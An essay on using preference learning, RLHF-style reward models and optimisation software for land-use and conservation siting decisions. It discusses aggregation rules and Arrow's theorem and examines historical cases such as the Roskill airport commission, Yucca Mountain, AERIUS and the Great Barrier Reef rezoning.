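People may find it easier to choose between two complete plans than to assign farmland a numerical value. AI developers use a similar idea when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a program learns a reward that fits their choices, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce outputs with a high reward.

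Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out the usual way to learn the reward, which is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every option has a hidden score r, and that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If the scores are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, they choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to both scores would not change any prediction.

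The problem arises when the program pools everybody's answers. Suppose 70% of the answers favour plan A over plan B. The model gives A a score about 0.85 higher, and the optimiser chooses A. But the program would learn the same scores from a town where everybody leans slightly towards A and sometimes picks B as from a town where 30% of residents would lose their livelihoods under A and reject it every time.

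Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single learned reward must serve some groups badly when groups want different things. The minimum shortfall for a group grows as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the feedback shrinks. They also trained a small language model to write film reviews, using feedback from a majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. The model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length, even though a short, positive review would have satisfied everyone. Land-use preferences could behave differently from preferences about text, but the averaging works the same way whatever people are comparing.

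### Adding human feedback to CAPTAIN

Silvestro and colleagues propose using this kind of learning in CAPTAIN, their reinforcement-learning program for choosing conservation areas. Their 2026 paper describes a framework and reports no results from a real community. CAPTAIN would first draw up a plan from biological and cost data, as it does now. Local people would respond to the plan, perhaps in a citizens' jury or an online survey, and the program would optimise again with a reward that includes their feedback. The team would repeat the last two steps until the plan was satisfactory.

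People could give feedback in several ways. The simplest is to choose between pairs of plans, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. People could also mark places on a map, such as hunting grounds or sacred sites, and software would smooth the marks into a surface of rewards and penalties. If they gave written or spoken comments, a language model would convert these into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. The program would then derive a pattern of preferences from the embeddings.

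Each conversion involves choices that could affect the plan. The smoothing method determines how far the penalty for disturbing a sacred site spreads beyond the site. The size of the penalty matters even more, because if it is finite, the program will accept a plan that disturbs the site whenever the gains elsewhere are large enough. The people who marked the site may have meant that nobody should touch it, however large the gains. The embeddings might also misplace a community's comments if the language model has seen little of how that community talks about land. Silvestro and colleagues warn that the texts used to train commercial language models severely under-represent Indigenous knowledge, although they raise this about simulated stakeholders.

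A number called alpha sets how much the feedback counts against the biological targets. Suppose one plan scores 10 for nature and 2 for local satisfaction, while another scores 7 and 6. If the program adds the nature score to alpha times the satisfaction score, it ranks the first plan higher when alpha is below 0.75 and the second higher when it is above. Silvestro and colleagues suggest varying alpha to show what each side gives up, which would be useful. But the feedback can't determine alpha, because alpha sets how much the feedback counts. Residents could vote on it, but somebody would have to decide whether people outside the area, who may also care about the species, get a vote.

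The proposal is careful about whose feedback gets in. Its authors warn of "elite capture", in which the most vocal, accessible or digitally literate people dominate what the program learns. One remedy they consider is to learn a separate reward for each group and then average the groups with weights, giving more weight to vulnerable or historically displaced people. They worry that this could still produce a compromise that satisfies nobody, so they prefer a rule from Chakraborty and colleagues. For each plan, the program finds the group that does worst under it, and it then chooses the plan under which that group does best:

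chosen plan = the plan with the highest value of min(R₁, R₂, …, R_M)

Here R₁ to R_M are the rewards of the M groups. The rule protects a minority from a plan that makes most people very happy at the minority's expense. It can't satisfy everybody when groups want opposite things. The paper suggests using the resulting plans as options for public deliberation.

Before involving real people, the team would test the software on language models playing stakeholders, such as a local official or a community representative. Engineers could then find out how much feedback it takes to change a plan and what happens when the feedback is contradictory. Silvestro and colleagues insist that this is engineering calibration and "never" a substitute for genuine engagement, since a simulation lacks the authority and lived experience of the people it imitates. The warning matters because simulated residents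 are cheap and always available, and a hurried agency might be tempted to consult only them.

### Three plans and three rules

An invented example shows how much the rule for combining groups' satisfaction scores matters. Group X makes up 70% of residents and group Y 30%. Everyone agrees on how satisfied each group would be under each of three plans, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Group X | Group Y | Average over residents | Average over groups | Worst-off group |
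|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | **6.6** | 5.0 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.5 | **5** |
| R | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | **6.0** | 3 |

If every resident counts equally, P wins with 6.6. If every group counts equally, R wins with 6.0. If the aim is to make the worst-off group as satisfied as possible, Q wins with 5. More accurate satisfaction scores would not show which rule is right.

The worst-off rule can choose a plan that no weighting of the groups would select. Let w be the weight on X, with the rest on Y. P has the highest weighted average when w is above 4/7, R has the highest when w is below 4/7, and all three plans tie at exactly 4/7. An official who prefers Q, the middle plan, therefore can't make it the sole winner by adjusting the weights. If Q were slightly worse for both groups, at 5.9 and 4.9, no weight would select it even in a tie, but the worst-off rule would still choose it.

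All three rules have awkward results. Averaging over residents leaves Y with a score of 1. Averaging over groups depends on who counts as a group. If an analyst splits X into farmers and shopkeepers with identical scores, X's side gets two-thirds of the weight and P wins. That split doesn't affect the worst-off rule, but the rule ignores group size, so it would give the same answer if Y were 1% of residents. If Q were unavailable, it would choose R and leave 70% of residents at 3.

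It also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Y claimed that Q was worth only 2 to it, the worst-off rule would switch to R, Y's favourite. Every rule in the example relies on scores that people could misreport. A public body that learns weights from feedback should expect organised groups to realise this.

There is also a problem with how Silvestro and colleagues combine their methods. The worst-off rule depends on whether X's 6 under plan Q is higher than Y's 5, but Bradley-Terry scores show only differences within a group. If we add 6 to all of Y's scores, the model predicts the same choices by Y, but the worst-off rule now picks P. If we subtract 3 instead, it picks R. So the rule can pick any of the three plans, depending on a constant that cannot be determined from Y's choices.

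Analysts can get round this with a convention, such as scoring each group's least preferred plan 0 and its favourite 10. That would treat one group's slightly longer walk to the beach as being as great a loss as another group's eviction. Averages have a related problem, because they depend on the size of each group's unit of satisfaction. If one group answers more consistently than another, the Bradley-Terry model gives it larger differences in score, whether or not it has more at stake.

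### What Arrow's theorem implies

People sometimes cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem as proof that no method of combining preferences can be fair. Arrow actually proved something narrower, about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He asked that such a rule should

- accept any combination of individual rankings;
- always produce a complete and consistent collective ranking;
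- rank one option above another if everybody does;
- order any two options using only people's rankings of those two;
- not simply follow one person's ranking whatever the others want.

No rule meets all five conditions. The fourth is the least intuitive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example of a rule that breaks it. Fifteen people rank four options, and each option gets points for its place in each ranking. One option beats another by 52 points to 51. Then one person rearranges her ranking without changing which of those two she prefers, and the other option wins by 52 to 51.

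The theorem also applies when one official combines several criteria. Suppose design A is cheapest, followed by B and C. The order is B, C, A on landscape and C, A, B on farmland. A ranks above B on two of the three criteria, B ranks above C on two, and C ranks above A on two. An official who follows the majority of criteria will find that every design loses to another, even if every ranking is correct.

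But Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the three methods in the example, because they all use more information than rankings. According to the encyclopedia, rules that meet the other conditions become possible once people's levels of welfare, or their gains and losses, can be compared. The economists Blackorby and Bossert call using richer information the most promising way around Arrow's result. Arrow himself thought that comparing welfare between people was meaningless, which would rule out that approach. Yet most people would agree that a family losing its home is worse off than a family losing its view. They might disagree about how much worse off, and calculating an average requires knowing that.

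There is another way around the theorem when preferences are similar enough in structure. In the example, X ranks the plans P, Q, R and Y ranks them R, Q, P. Both treat Q as the middle option, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that majority voting can't produce a cycle when everyone's preferences fit a single line like this. Majority voting would choose P. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a consistent decision here, but that may not reassure Y, who ranks P last.

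The theorem implies that software can't use people's rankings alone to produce a collective ranking that meets all five fairness conditions. Developers have to drop a condition or decide how to compare one person's loss with another's. Either choice is a value judgement, and they would still have to make it if they collected more feedback.

### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers and economists think searching for the right weight is a mistake because some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale. Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998) make this argument about environmental decisions in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*.

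Under strong comparability, a single term such as "better" or "more valuable" ranks all the options. Under weak comparability, no single term ranks all the options and conflicts between values remain, but people can still choose rationally by using practical judgement. Options can therefore be compared even when their values are incommensurable in this sense. For example, a council can have good reasons for choosing a marsh over a marina without having a unit that measures both.

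Their philosophical argument starts from the word "good". A good economist is a person, but she isn't necessarily a good person, because the meaning of "good" depends on the noun that goes with it. Similarly, a site may be a good habitat and a bad harbour, so if someone asks whether it is better than another site, the sensible reply is "A better what?" We therefore can't assume that one scale lies behind all these uses, though people could still construct one for a particular decision, as officials do when they agree on a scoring sheet.

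Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher who wrote about economic planning after the First World War, gave a more practical example. Two factories make the same amount of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons. Market prices would show which is cheaper today. But Neurath thought a planner also had to consider whether solar or water power would replace coal, and whether burning coal now might leave later generations to freeze. This requires a forecast, but also a judgment about what we owe to future people, who can't be surveyed.

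Some people also refuse to trade one value for another at all. Martinez-Alier and colleagues describe how the Uwa people of Colombia declared their land sacred to keep out foreign oil companies. A researcher who asked how much money would compensate the Uwa, or who recorded their refusal as a very large number, would have misunderstood them. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* (Latombe, Arbieu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar divide over animals. Someone who thinks that animals have an inalienable right to life will reject killing some of them to reduce overall suffering, however large the reduction.

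Multi-criteria analysis can accommodate such views if it doesn't simply add up weighted scores. Martinez-Alier and colleagues suggest limiting how far one criterion can compensate for another, for instance with a veto threshold, a level below which an option fails whatever its other merits. In the three-plan example, a rule that rejects any plan scoring below 4 for either group leaves only Q. Each group could have its own threshold on its own scale, so nobody would need to compare X's satisfaction with Y's. Somebody would still have to set the thresholds, since both Q and R pass if the minimum is 2 and no plan passes if it is 7.

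### Does every decision imply a trade-off anyway?

The standard reply is that every decision weighs values, even if the people making it refuse to do so explicitly. A ministry that declines to spend £10m on moving a road away from a wood values the wood at less than £10m. On this view, it is better to state a price openly and apply it consistently than to leave it unstated and call the decision a judgement.

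The reply is right that money spent on burying a cable can't also pay for a hospital, and that protecting a place costs those who would have earned a living from the oil, even if the place is called sacred. Martinez-Alier and colleagues also accept part of the criticism. They agree that multi-criteria methods don't differ much from cost-benefit analysis if they let every loss be offset and compute a single measure of utility. They defend only methods that restrict such offsetting.

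But this price is inferred from the decision rather than measured beforehand, so it can't justify the decision. The ministry's refusal to move the road implies that the wood was worth at most £10m, and only if officials knew the facts and had the money. If ministers had moved the road, the same reasoning would have implied that the wood was worth at least £10m.

The implied weights may not exist in the form the reply suggests. An official who chooses the slightly worse version of plan Q, at 5.9 and 4.9, makes a trade-off between X and Y, but no fixed weights on the two groups would produce her choice. An economist could find a different formula that does, such as multiplying the two scores. Some formula will always fit a consistent ranking of a short list of options, so the formula only describes her choice and gives people who disagree with her no new reason to accept it.

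The reply is most useful as a test of consistency. If a planning body refuses to pay £100,000 per home to move one power line but then pays £600,000 per home to move another, residents on the first route can fairly ask why. There may be a good reason. For example, the second line might have crossed a school playground, and nobody had thought to include playgrounds in the criteria.

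## What happened when siting was left to calculation?

Governments have rarely let a formula choose a site outright, but several have relied heavily on one, hoping that people would accept a calculated answer more readily than a minister's preference. These attempts went wrong for different reasons. Some calculations used poor data, which is the main problem that more computing power can help with. Others addressed the wrong question or used weights that many people rejected. In some cases, the people affected would have refused any result, because they had never agreed that anyone could impose one on them.

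### Pricing a third London airport

In 1967 the British government decided to expand Stansted airport in Essex against the advice of its own inspector. After fierce protests, it ordered a new inquiry the following year by a seven-member commission, chaired by the High Court judge Eustace Roskill. The thinking, according to David McKie's history, cited in the House of Commons Library's *Aviation proposals for airport Thames Estuary* (2013), was that pressure groups could not influence an impartial commission and that the public might accept its findings more readily than a report written in Whitehall.

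The commission cut about 80 sites to four. Three were inland, including Cublington in Buckinghamshire, and the fourth was Foulness on the Essex coast, where engineers would build the runways on reclaimed land. According to Needham, Foulness ranked 13th on the long list and reached the shortlist because one commissioner, the planner Colin Buchanan, insisted. If the commission had followed the ranking strictly, it would have dropped Foulness, which the government later chose, before anyone had studied it closely.

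The research team then compared the four by cost-benefit analysis. It priced aircraft noise by its effect on house prices (Boyle, 2015). If similar houses sell for less under a flight path, the difference can be used to estimate what buyers would pay for quiet. This is a sensible use of evidence, but, like willingness to pay, it favours the rich. If noise takes 10% off every price, a £10,000 house adds £1,000 to the total cost of noise and a £3,000 house adds £300, even though both families hear the same aircraft.

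Travel time mattered more to the result. According to Hansard (1971), Parliament's official record, Lord Molson, who chaired the Council for the Protection of Rural England, told the House of Lords that the journey from King's Cross would take 39 minutes to Cublington and 44 to Foulness. He found it hard to take a five-minute difference seriously. But if 50 million passengers a year each lost five minutes, and an hour was worth £1, the loss would be about £4.2m a year. Another peer, Lord Silkin, said in the same debate that Foulness came out £100m more expensive than Cublington and that travellers' extra costs made up £71m of this. The method rested on the assumption that enough short delays can outweigh the destruction of a village.

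The team had more difficulty with Stewkley's Norman church, which stood in the way of a runway at Cublington. John Adams reports that the analysis valued it at its fire insurance value, about £50,000. Boyle says the insurance figure was a team member's joke that reached the press. Either way, it would have been a poor measure, because insurance pays for a new building, which could not replace a Norman church. In its published reasons, reprinted in Action Forum's *Diary of Third London Airport at Foulness* (1971), the commission called the loss of the church a harsh sacrifice and added that it could be moved.

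All the commissioners except Buchanan recommended Cublington. They expected it to attract about 12 million more passenger journeys than Foulness in 1991, and they feared that Foulness would never earn a proper return. They also argued that Foulness might not reduce noise overall, because Luton airport would grow if Foulness were built but would effectively go out of business if Cublington were. Foulness and Luton together would disturb more households than Cublington alone.

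Critics accused the commission of adding apples to pears and giving the answer in oranges, and *Cost‑Benefit Analysis in Transport* records one who called the appraisal "nonsense on stilts". This was partly unfair. The commissioners considered more than which site had the lowest total cost, and they wrote that in their "collective and subjective judgment" Foulness might be the better site on planning grounds. According to Hansard, Anthony Crosland, who had helped set up the commission as a minister, pointed out in the Commons that page after page of its report dealt with noise, regional planning and the environment. Still, Lord Dowding was probably right that without the high cost of passengers' journeys the commission would have chosen Foulness.

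The £100m gap was less than 2% of the scheme's total cost of £5,400m. Silkin said that the report allowed a margin of error of about £50m. He subtracted that margin and the travellers' £71m and concluded that the gap had disappeared. That did not follow, because an error can run in either direction, so the true gap might as easily have been £150m, and a traveller's lost time is a real loss even if no public body pays for it. The analysis also left out the work that Buchanan thought an airport at Foulness would bring to the poorer districts of east London and south Essex, because the researchers could not put a figure on that benefit. Dowding had seen one estimate that would have cut the cost of Foulness by £100m, as much as the entire gap.

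Buchanan objected mainly that an airport at any of the inland sites would be an environmental disaster, and that Cublington, in the open country between London and Birmingham, would be the worst choice. The government agreed with him. According to Hansard, the trade secretary, John Davies, told the Commons in April 1971 that Foulness would cost about £150m more, discounted to 1982. He said he did not dispute the commission's calculations, but he thought sparing the countryside was worth the money.

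Davies also changed the commission's assumption that people would be largely free to choose which airport they used. Ministers could limit flights at Luton and Heathrow and set charges that favoured Foulness. The commission's forecasts of airport use, and so of noise around Luton, therefore depended partly on government policy, which the government was entitled to change.

The people with the most influence on the decision were not necessarily those with the most to lose. In a debate recorded in Hansard, a speaker told the Lords that the campaign against Cublington had more than 60,000 members and had raised about £55,000. Lord Greenwood warned his colleagues not to favour a site because its middle-class residents knew how to use the press. At Foulness the local councils had welcomed the airport, but Stephen McAdden, an MP whose constituents it would affect, complained that nobody had consulted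 the residents. The calculation had at least included people who had no campaign, but counting people's losses doesn't compensate them. Roskill's letter in Hansard (1970) shows that the majority had recommended payments for those who would suffer the worst noise at Cublington. Silkin pointed out that existing law gave nothing to households whose property the state did not buy.

Nobody built the airport at Foulness either. Reports in 1973 suggested that London would need no new runways before 1986, if then, and a new government abandoned the project in 1974. Yet the commission's passenger forecast was good. According to Kay (2012), in *London’s new airport held to ransom by folly*, the commission expected London's airports to handle about 100 million passengers by 2000, and they handled 115 million. But the number of runways London needs also depends on how many people fit in each aircraft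 and how intensively controllers use the existing runways. Crosland thought the central error was to choose sites before asking whether anyone needed four runways. He had helped to write the commission's instructions, which covered "the timing of the need for a four-runway airport" and so took that need for granted. Much of the mistake therefore came before the calculation began.

The commission's work was still worth doing. Crosland reckoned that the £1.5m spent on it had prevented a faulty £300m investment at Stansted. He also credited the commissioners with challenging the Ministry of Defence, which had resisted giving up its firing range near Foulness until they changed its mind. When ministers overruled the commission, they had to state what doing so would cost.

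### Five sites for nuclear waste

In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to nominate at least five sites for an underground store for spent reactor fuel, then recommend three of them for detailed study. The department proposed three in a 1984 draft, and reviewers criticised how it had ranked the sites. It then commissioned a multiattribute utility analysis, a form of multi-criteria analysis that also accounts for uncertain outcomes. Technical staff estimated how each site would perform on deaths among workers and the public, damage to nature and communities, financial cost, and leaks of radioactivity over many thousands of years. Senior managers supplied the value judgements, including how much extra money was worth spending to avoid one expected death.

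The department published the analysis and its recommendation in May 1986.

| Site | Rock | Rank in the analysis | Recommended for study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff (compacted volcanic ash) | 1 | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 2 | No |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 3 | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 4 | No |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 5 | Yes |

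The department had a defensible reason for choosing the site that came last. It wanted three kinds of rock, in case a study found a flaw that ruled out every site of one kind. Suppose each kind of rock has an independent 20% chance of being ruled out in this way. The three highest-ranked sites include only two kinds of rock, so the chance that all three fail is 4%. With one site each in tuff, salt and basalt, it falls to 0.8%. Conservation planners would recognise this as complementarity.

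The argument doesn't explain everything. Hanford was useful insurance only if the government would have built there, at several billion dollars more than at Yucca Mountain. Variety of rock also doesn't explain why the Texas site replaced the Mississippi one, since both were salt. The three recommended sites were the same three as in the 1984 draft, and critics in Congress and the affected states suspected that the department had kept its old list and looked for reasons afterwards. They could make that case because the department had published a ranking and then departed from it. If officials had relied on their general experience instead, outsiders would have had much less evidence.

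The weights mattered less here than they did for the airport. The analysts expected all five sites to contain the waste very well, so the ranking depended largely on cost, and Yucca Mountain stayed first under a wide range of weights. In 1987 Congress dropped the other sites and ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain. Nevada, which has no nuclear power stations, fought the project for decades. Its governor vetoed the site in 2002, Congress overrode him, and the Obama administration later stopped the work. No waste has gone into the mountain. Some of Nevada's objections concerned water and earthquakes, which more study could address, but the state also objected that the other states had used their votes to send it everyone's waste, and a higher score for Yucca Mountain would not have answered that objection.

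### A housing formula for England

English councils have to plan for new homes, and since 2018 a national formula has given each of them a starting figure. In August 2020 the housing ministry proposed a new formula in its consultation *Changes to the current planning system*. The baseline was either 0.5% of the homes a council already had or the yearly growth in households that statisticians projected, whichever was larger. The formula then raised it where homes were expensive:

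homes a year = baseline × [1 + 0.25 × (R − 4)/4 + 0.25 × (R − R₁₀)]

R is the typical house price divided by typical local earnings, and R₁₀ is the same ratio ten years earlier. Two invented districts each have 100,000 homes and projected growth of 400 households a year, so both have a baseline of 500. In the first, the ratio has risen from 8 to 12, so the formula multiplies the baseline by 2.5, for a total of 1,250 homes a year. In the second, the ratio has stayed at 5, and the result is 531. If the ministry had used 0.125 instead of 0.25 in both places, the first district would have to plan for 875 homes a year and the second for 516.

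Housing data alone could not settle the right value of that number. Economists can estimate how much new building would lower prices, but the formula also had to produce a national total that suited the government's promise of 300,000 homes a year. The proposed version gave about 337,000. A separate white paper that month, *Planning for the Future*, proposed to make councils' housing numbers binding, which would have made them much closer to decisions than starting figures.

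The ministry had a good argument for its choice, since high prices are a sign that more people want to live in a place than can afford to. But the formula gave large increases to many rural and suburban districts in the south, and lower figures than before to some northern cities that the government had promised to help. Conservative MPs, who understood the calculation but disliked its weights, rebelled. They called the formula a "mutant algorithm", borrowing the prime minister's description of the program that had given school pupils disputed exam grades that summer. The opposition grew so quickly because anyone with a spreadsheet could work out the number for their own district.

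The government withdrew the proposal in December 2020. It kept the 2018 formula and added 35% to the figures for England's 20 largest towns and cities. The 35% was as much a choice as the 0.25 had been, but it put the extra homes where fewer of the government's own MPs would object. In December 2024 a Labour government brought in a formula that starts from 0.8% of existing homes and again adds more where prices are high, with a national total of around 370,000. The protest had defeated one set of weights, but a different majority later adopted a rather similar set. In both disputes, existing residents could vote in the affected districts, while many of the people who would have moved into the new homes lived and voted elsewhere.

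### The model behind Dutch nature permits

The airport commission made one recommendation, which a minister could quickly reject, whereas AERIUS, a Dutch government calculator, affects thousands of separate permits. A farmer or builder enters a project's expected emissions, and the program models how much nitrogen will drift onto each one-hectare hexagon of protected natural areas. Nitrogen fertilises grasses, which spread and crowd out the plants of heaths and bogs.

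EU law lets authorities approve a project near a protected site only when they are certain it will not damage the site. From 2015 the Netherlands approved many projects on the expectation that later measures would reduce nitrogen. In May 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, rejected this approach because nobody could be sure the reductions would come. The ruling left no general threshold below which a project's nitrogen contribution could be ignored. The nitrogen calculator rounds to two decimal places, so a result as small as 0.005 moles per hectare a year could now block a permit.

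A mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams, so 0.005 moles per hectare per year is 0.07 grams. Total deposition on Dutch nature often exceeds 1,000 moles, or 14 kilograms, per hectare per year. No instrument could detect the project's share, so neither the farmer nor a neighbour who opposes the farm can check the result by measuring. The 0.005 figure came from rounding, and ecologists had not chosen it as the point where harm begins.

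In 2020 an expert committee under Leen Hordijk concluded that the Dutch models were good enough for national estimates but that AERIUS was not fit for use in permit decisions. The law required more detail than the science could supply. Errors that are large for a single hectare can cancel out over a country, so a model may get the national total roughly right and still be badly wrong about one corner of a heath. The committee also criticised AERIUS for counting traffic emissions only within five kilometres of the road while following emissions from other sources, such as farms, much farther.

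That is a failure of data, or at least of precision, but better data would not remove the value judgement. In April 2025 ministers announced plans to raise the lower limit to 1 mole, 200 times the old figure, on scientific advice that smaller amounts cannot reliably be traced to a single project. That advice doesn't show that smaller amounts are harmless, because 500 projects that each add 0.9 moles to the same hectare would together add 450. Someone has to decide whether the farmer or the heath bears the risk when the model's results are inconclusive. The European rule puts it on the farmer by requiring certainty that a project will do no harm, which treats a missed harm as far worse than a false alarm.

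Courts meanwhile made the rules stricter. In December 2024 the Council of State ruled that businesses could no longer avoid needing a permit by offsetting new emissions against old ones on the same site. In January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the state to bring half of the nitrogen-sensitive nature area below its critical level by the end of 2030. The models contributed to that judgment too, because without national estimates of deposition the judges could hardly have said how far the state was from its target. The problem was using the same models to tell one farmer that 0.07 grams was too much.

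### When legislators set the weight

The European Union has tried to settle the value question before anyone runs a calculation. Its revised renewable energy directive, adopted in 2023, requires authorities to presume that wind, solar and similar projects are in the overriding public interest when weighing them against certain protections for nature and water. The presumption lasts until the EU reaches climate neutrality. The directive also required each member state to designate "renewables acceleration areas" by February 2026, where development should have little effect on the environment. Most projects that follow an area's rules can skip a full environmental assessment of their own.

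Siting still relies heavily on maps. States have to exclude protected nature sites and the main migration routes of birds, give priority to places such as roofs, car parks and industrial land, and use data such as maps of where wildlife is sensitive. Software can combine those layers quickly. But elected legislators decided in a public process how much weight to give renewable energy, and people who disagree know whom to blame. That is better than having an analyst pick a coefficient to produce the desired total.

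A presumption is also weaker than a fixed weight, because an authority can still find that a particular wind farm would do too much harm, and a member state can limit the presumption for certain areas or technologies if it gives reasons. It is harder to predict how often officials will do so. Under the directive, some intermediate steps of a permit in acceleration areas count as approved if the authority misses its deadline, although the final decision still needs an explicit answer. This comes close to deciding by default, and an error in the map could pass through several stages before anyone looks at the site. Much of the consent therefore depends on whether people hear about the map while it is still a draft, because the main argument is over by the time a developer arrives.

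### What carries over to AI

Most of these tools were not AI. Roskill's team assigned prices and added them up, the housing formula fits on one line, and AERIUS calculates how gases spread through the air. A modern learning system might have forecast air traffic better, and it might improve estimates of nitrogen where there are enough measurements to train it. Ministers could not have used it to determine whether the Vale of Aylesbury was worth £150m, nor could it have given Nevada a reason to accept other states' waste.

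The critics in these disputes relied on being able to examine each part of the calculation. Silkin could separate the travellers' £71m from the rest, and a backbench MP could find the number for her own constituency and trace it to house prices. If a large language model had recommended Cublington, it could have supplied fluent reasons, but there might have been no fixed formula behind them, and a second run might have weighed the same evidence differently. Opponents could then have disputed the reasons, but they would have had no calculation to redo. A public body can avoid much of this problem by having the model gather the inputs for a published formula, so that people can see the weights.

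AI also makes analysis much faster and easier, which is both attractive and dangerous. The Roskill Commission heard 246 witnesses and held 74 days of public hearings in the middle of 1970, and by the time it reported, ministers, campaigners and newspapers all knew what the argument was about. If a system compares 80 sites in an afternoon, people will have that time only if the government deliberately sets it aside. Governments can also use such a system for thousands of smaller decisions, as happened with AERIUS. Sixty thousand people may organise to stop an airport, but they are unlikely to organise over one farmer who is refused permission for a barn, and a minister is unlikely to explain to Parliament why the calculation was wrong in that case.

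## Can an algorithm settle which places to protect?

Algorithms can help a lot in choosing places to protect, because people are bad at finding sets of areas that complement each other. Four parcels allow only 16 possible plans, and an official could check them all. When planners divided Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park into about 16,000 pieces, the number of possible plans had 4,817 digits. Nobody can search that many by eye, and Kirkpatrick found in Tasmania that picking the richest places first doesn't solve the problem.

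The size of the algorithms' advantage is less clear, because neither the New South Wales figures nor the CAPTAIN experiments compare an algorithm with experienced planners who have the same data and targets. But with thousands of areas and dozens of species to cover, a team working by hand would probably waste a lot of land.

### Plans without action

A conservation plan protects land only if someone acts on it. In 2008 Andrew Knight and colleagues reviewed published conservation assessments and asked the researchers whether they had led to action. About two-thirds had not, mainly because most of the researchers had never planned for any. The figure is old and rests on the researchers' own accounts. It may also be a little unfair because, as Wyborn and Evans (2021) point out in *Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping*, some researchers want to improve the methods rather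 than guide a government.

A plan can go unused even when the people who made it want it carried out. According to MPA News, the Living Oceans Society, a Canadian charity, ran Marxan on about 32,000 areas off British Columbia with 93 layers of data. It distrusted any single "best" plan, so it looked for places that appeared repeatedly in good plans across hundreds or thousands of runs. The society began giving its results to the provincial and federal governments in 2000, but several years later those governments had still not started integrated planning. In 2023, governments and First Nations endorsed a network of protected areas for the northern part of that coast.

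Hugh Possingham, an ecologist who helped develop the ideas behind Marxan, told MPA News that a plan for land can go out of date within a year, before anybody carries it out. Private owners sell when it suits them, and somebody may clear a site in the meantime. At sea, a government often controls the whole area and can change all the rules on one day, as Australia's did on the Great Barrier Reef.

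### The Great Barrier Reef

The marine park covers 344,400 km², and before 2004 less than 5% of it was in no-take zones, where nobody may fish or collect. In the 2001 election campaign, Australia's governing parties promised to protect every type of habitat in the park adequately, which meant somebody had to decide how much protection was adequate.

The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *Report on the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Zoning Plan 2003* (2005) describes how the Authority chose which areas to protect. Experts, helped by fishers and others, divided the reef into 70 bioregions, each with its own mix of habitats and species. An independent committee of scientists then recommended that no-take zones cover at least 20% of every bioregion, and set rules for the size and number of the zones. The scientists stressed that 20% was a minimum, not an ideal amount. A lower figure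 would have put more species at risk and a higher one would have restricted fishing more, so the choice of 20% was partly a judgement about how to weigh those harms.

A second committee, which considered the people who used the reef, asked the planners to fit no-take zones around human values and activities as far as possible and to consider social costs and benefits. Its principles had no numbers attached, which put them at a disadvantage in any calculation. A program can check whether 20% of a bioregion lies inside the zones, but not whether a map has won "public understanding and acceptance".

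The planners gave Marxan at least 20 sets of data, and its developers had to revise the program for the job. Leanne Fernandes, who managed the rezoning, told MPA News that Marxan gave the planners a solid network to start from and a structured way to set objectives. But much of what they needed to know, such as which places mattered to recreational fishers, was "in people's heads, not in databases". They added this information by other means before publishing a draft.

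The Authority asked the public for comments twice. It received 10,190 submissions before the draft and 21,374 on the draft itself, when no earlier zoning plan for the reef had drawn more than 1,009. Day (2017), in *Effective public participation is fundamental for marine conservation*, recalls an outcry from fishers who saw for the first time how much the Authority meant to close. Many complained that a zone covered their special fishing spot, and then admitted that they had never told the planners where it was. (Fishers have good reason to keep such places secret, so no database was likely to contain them.)

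The Authority considered the content of the submissions but refused to count them as votes. The people who write in are not a random sample. Between the first and second rounds, conservation supporters' share of submissions fell from 37% to 24%, while recreational fishers' share rose from 36% to 45%. A program that learned its weights from this feedback would have shifted towards the fishers between 2002 and 2003, even if nobody had changed their mind. The planners also used telephone polls to learn the views of people who had not written in.

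The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority lists more than 60 major changes between the draft and final maps made in response to recreational fishers, and more than 30 that strengthened conservation. Around Lady Elliot Island, for example, the no-take zone leaves out shoals called the Banana Gutter and the West Warregoes, which local people had said were important for line fishing. The planners also made many zones roughly square, with edges running north–south and east–west, so that people in boats could tell where they were. Marxan's boundary weight favors compact zones but doesn't account for how easily people can follow their edges from a boat.

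According to Day, the draft would have closed around 30% of the park, and the final plan, after the bargaining, closed 33.5%. The Authority then checked the result against the scientists' recommendations.

| What the scientists recommended | What the final map achieved |
|---|---|
| At least 20% of the area of each bioregion | All 70 bioregions |
| At least 20% of the reef perimeter in each reef bioregion | 26 of 30, with a low of 15% |
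| Enough separate no-take zones in each bioregion | 69 of 70 bioregions |
| No-take zones at least 20 km across, except near the coast | 54 of 123 zones |
| Protection for special and unique places | 27 of 53 high-priority sites |

The planners kept to the 20% minimum for area everywhere but compromised on the size of the zones. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority says some of the recommendations conflicted, so no map could have met them all in full. A program would have needed a weight for each recommendation to make the same compromises, but the scientists had offered them as a package without ranking them.

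The percentages probably make the plan look slightly better than it was. Some bioregions got much more protection than others. The planners also avoided trawling grounds where they could, so trawlers may never have used part of the closed seabed anyway. Still, later surveys found large, quick increases in the fish and sharks that people had been catching, which would be surprising if the zones had closed only places where nobody wanted to fish.

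The map also didn't settle who should bear the costs. The government paid fishing businesses and others more than A$200 million in compensation, many times its first estimate. Day says the small charter-fishing industry had more political influence than the planners had expected. He coordinated the programme himself, so his praise for its public consultation calls for some caution. The number of changes to the map shows that the planners responded to people, but not whether those people had the most to lose.

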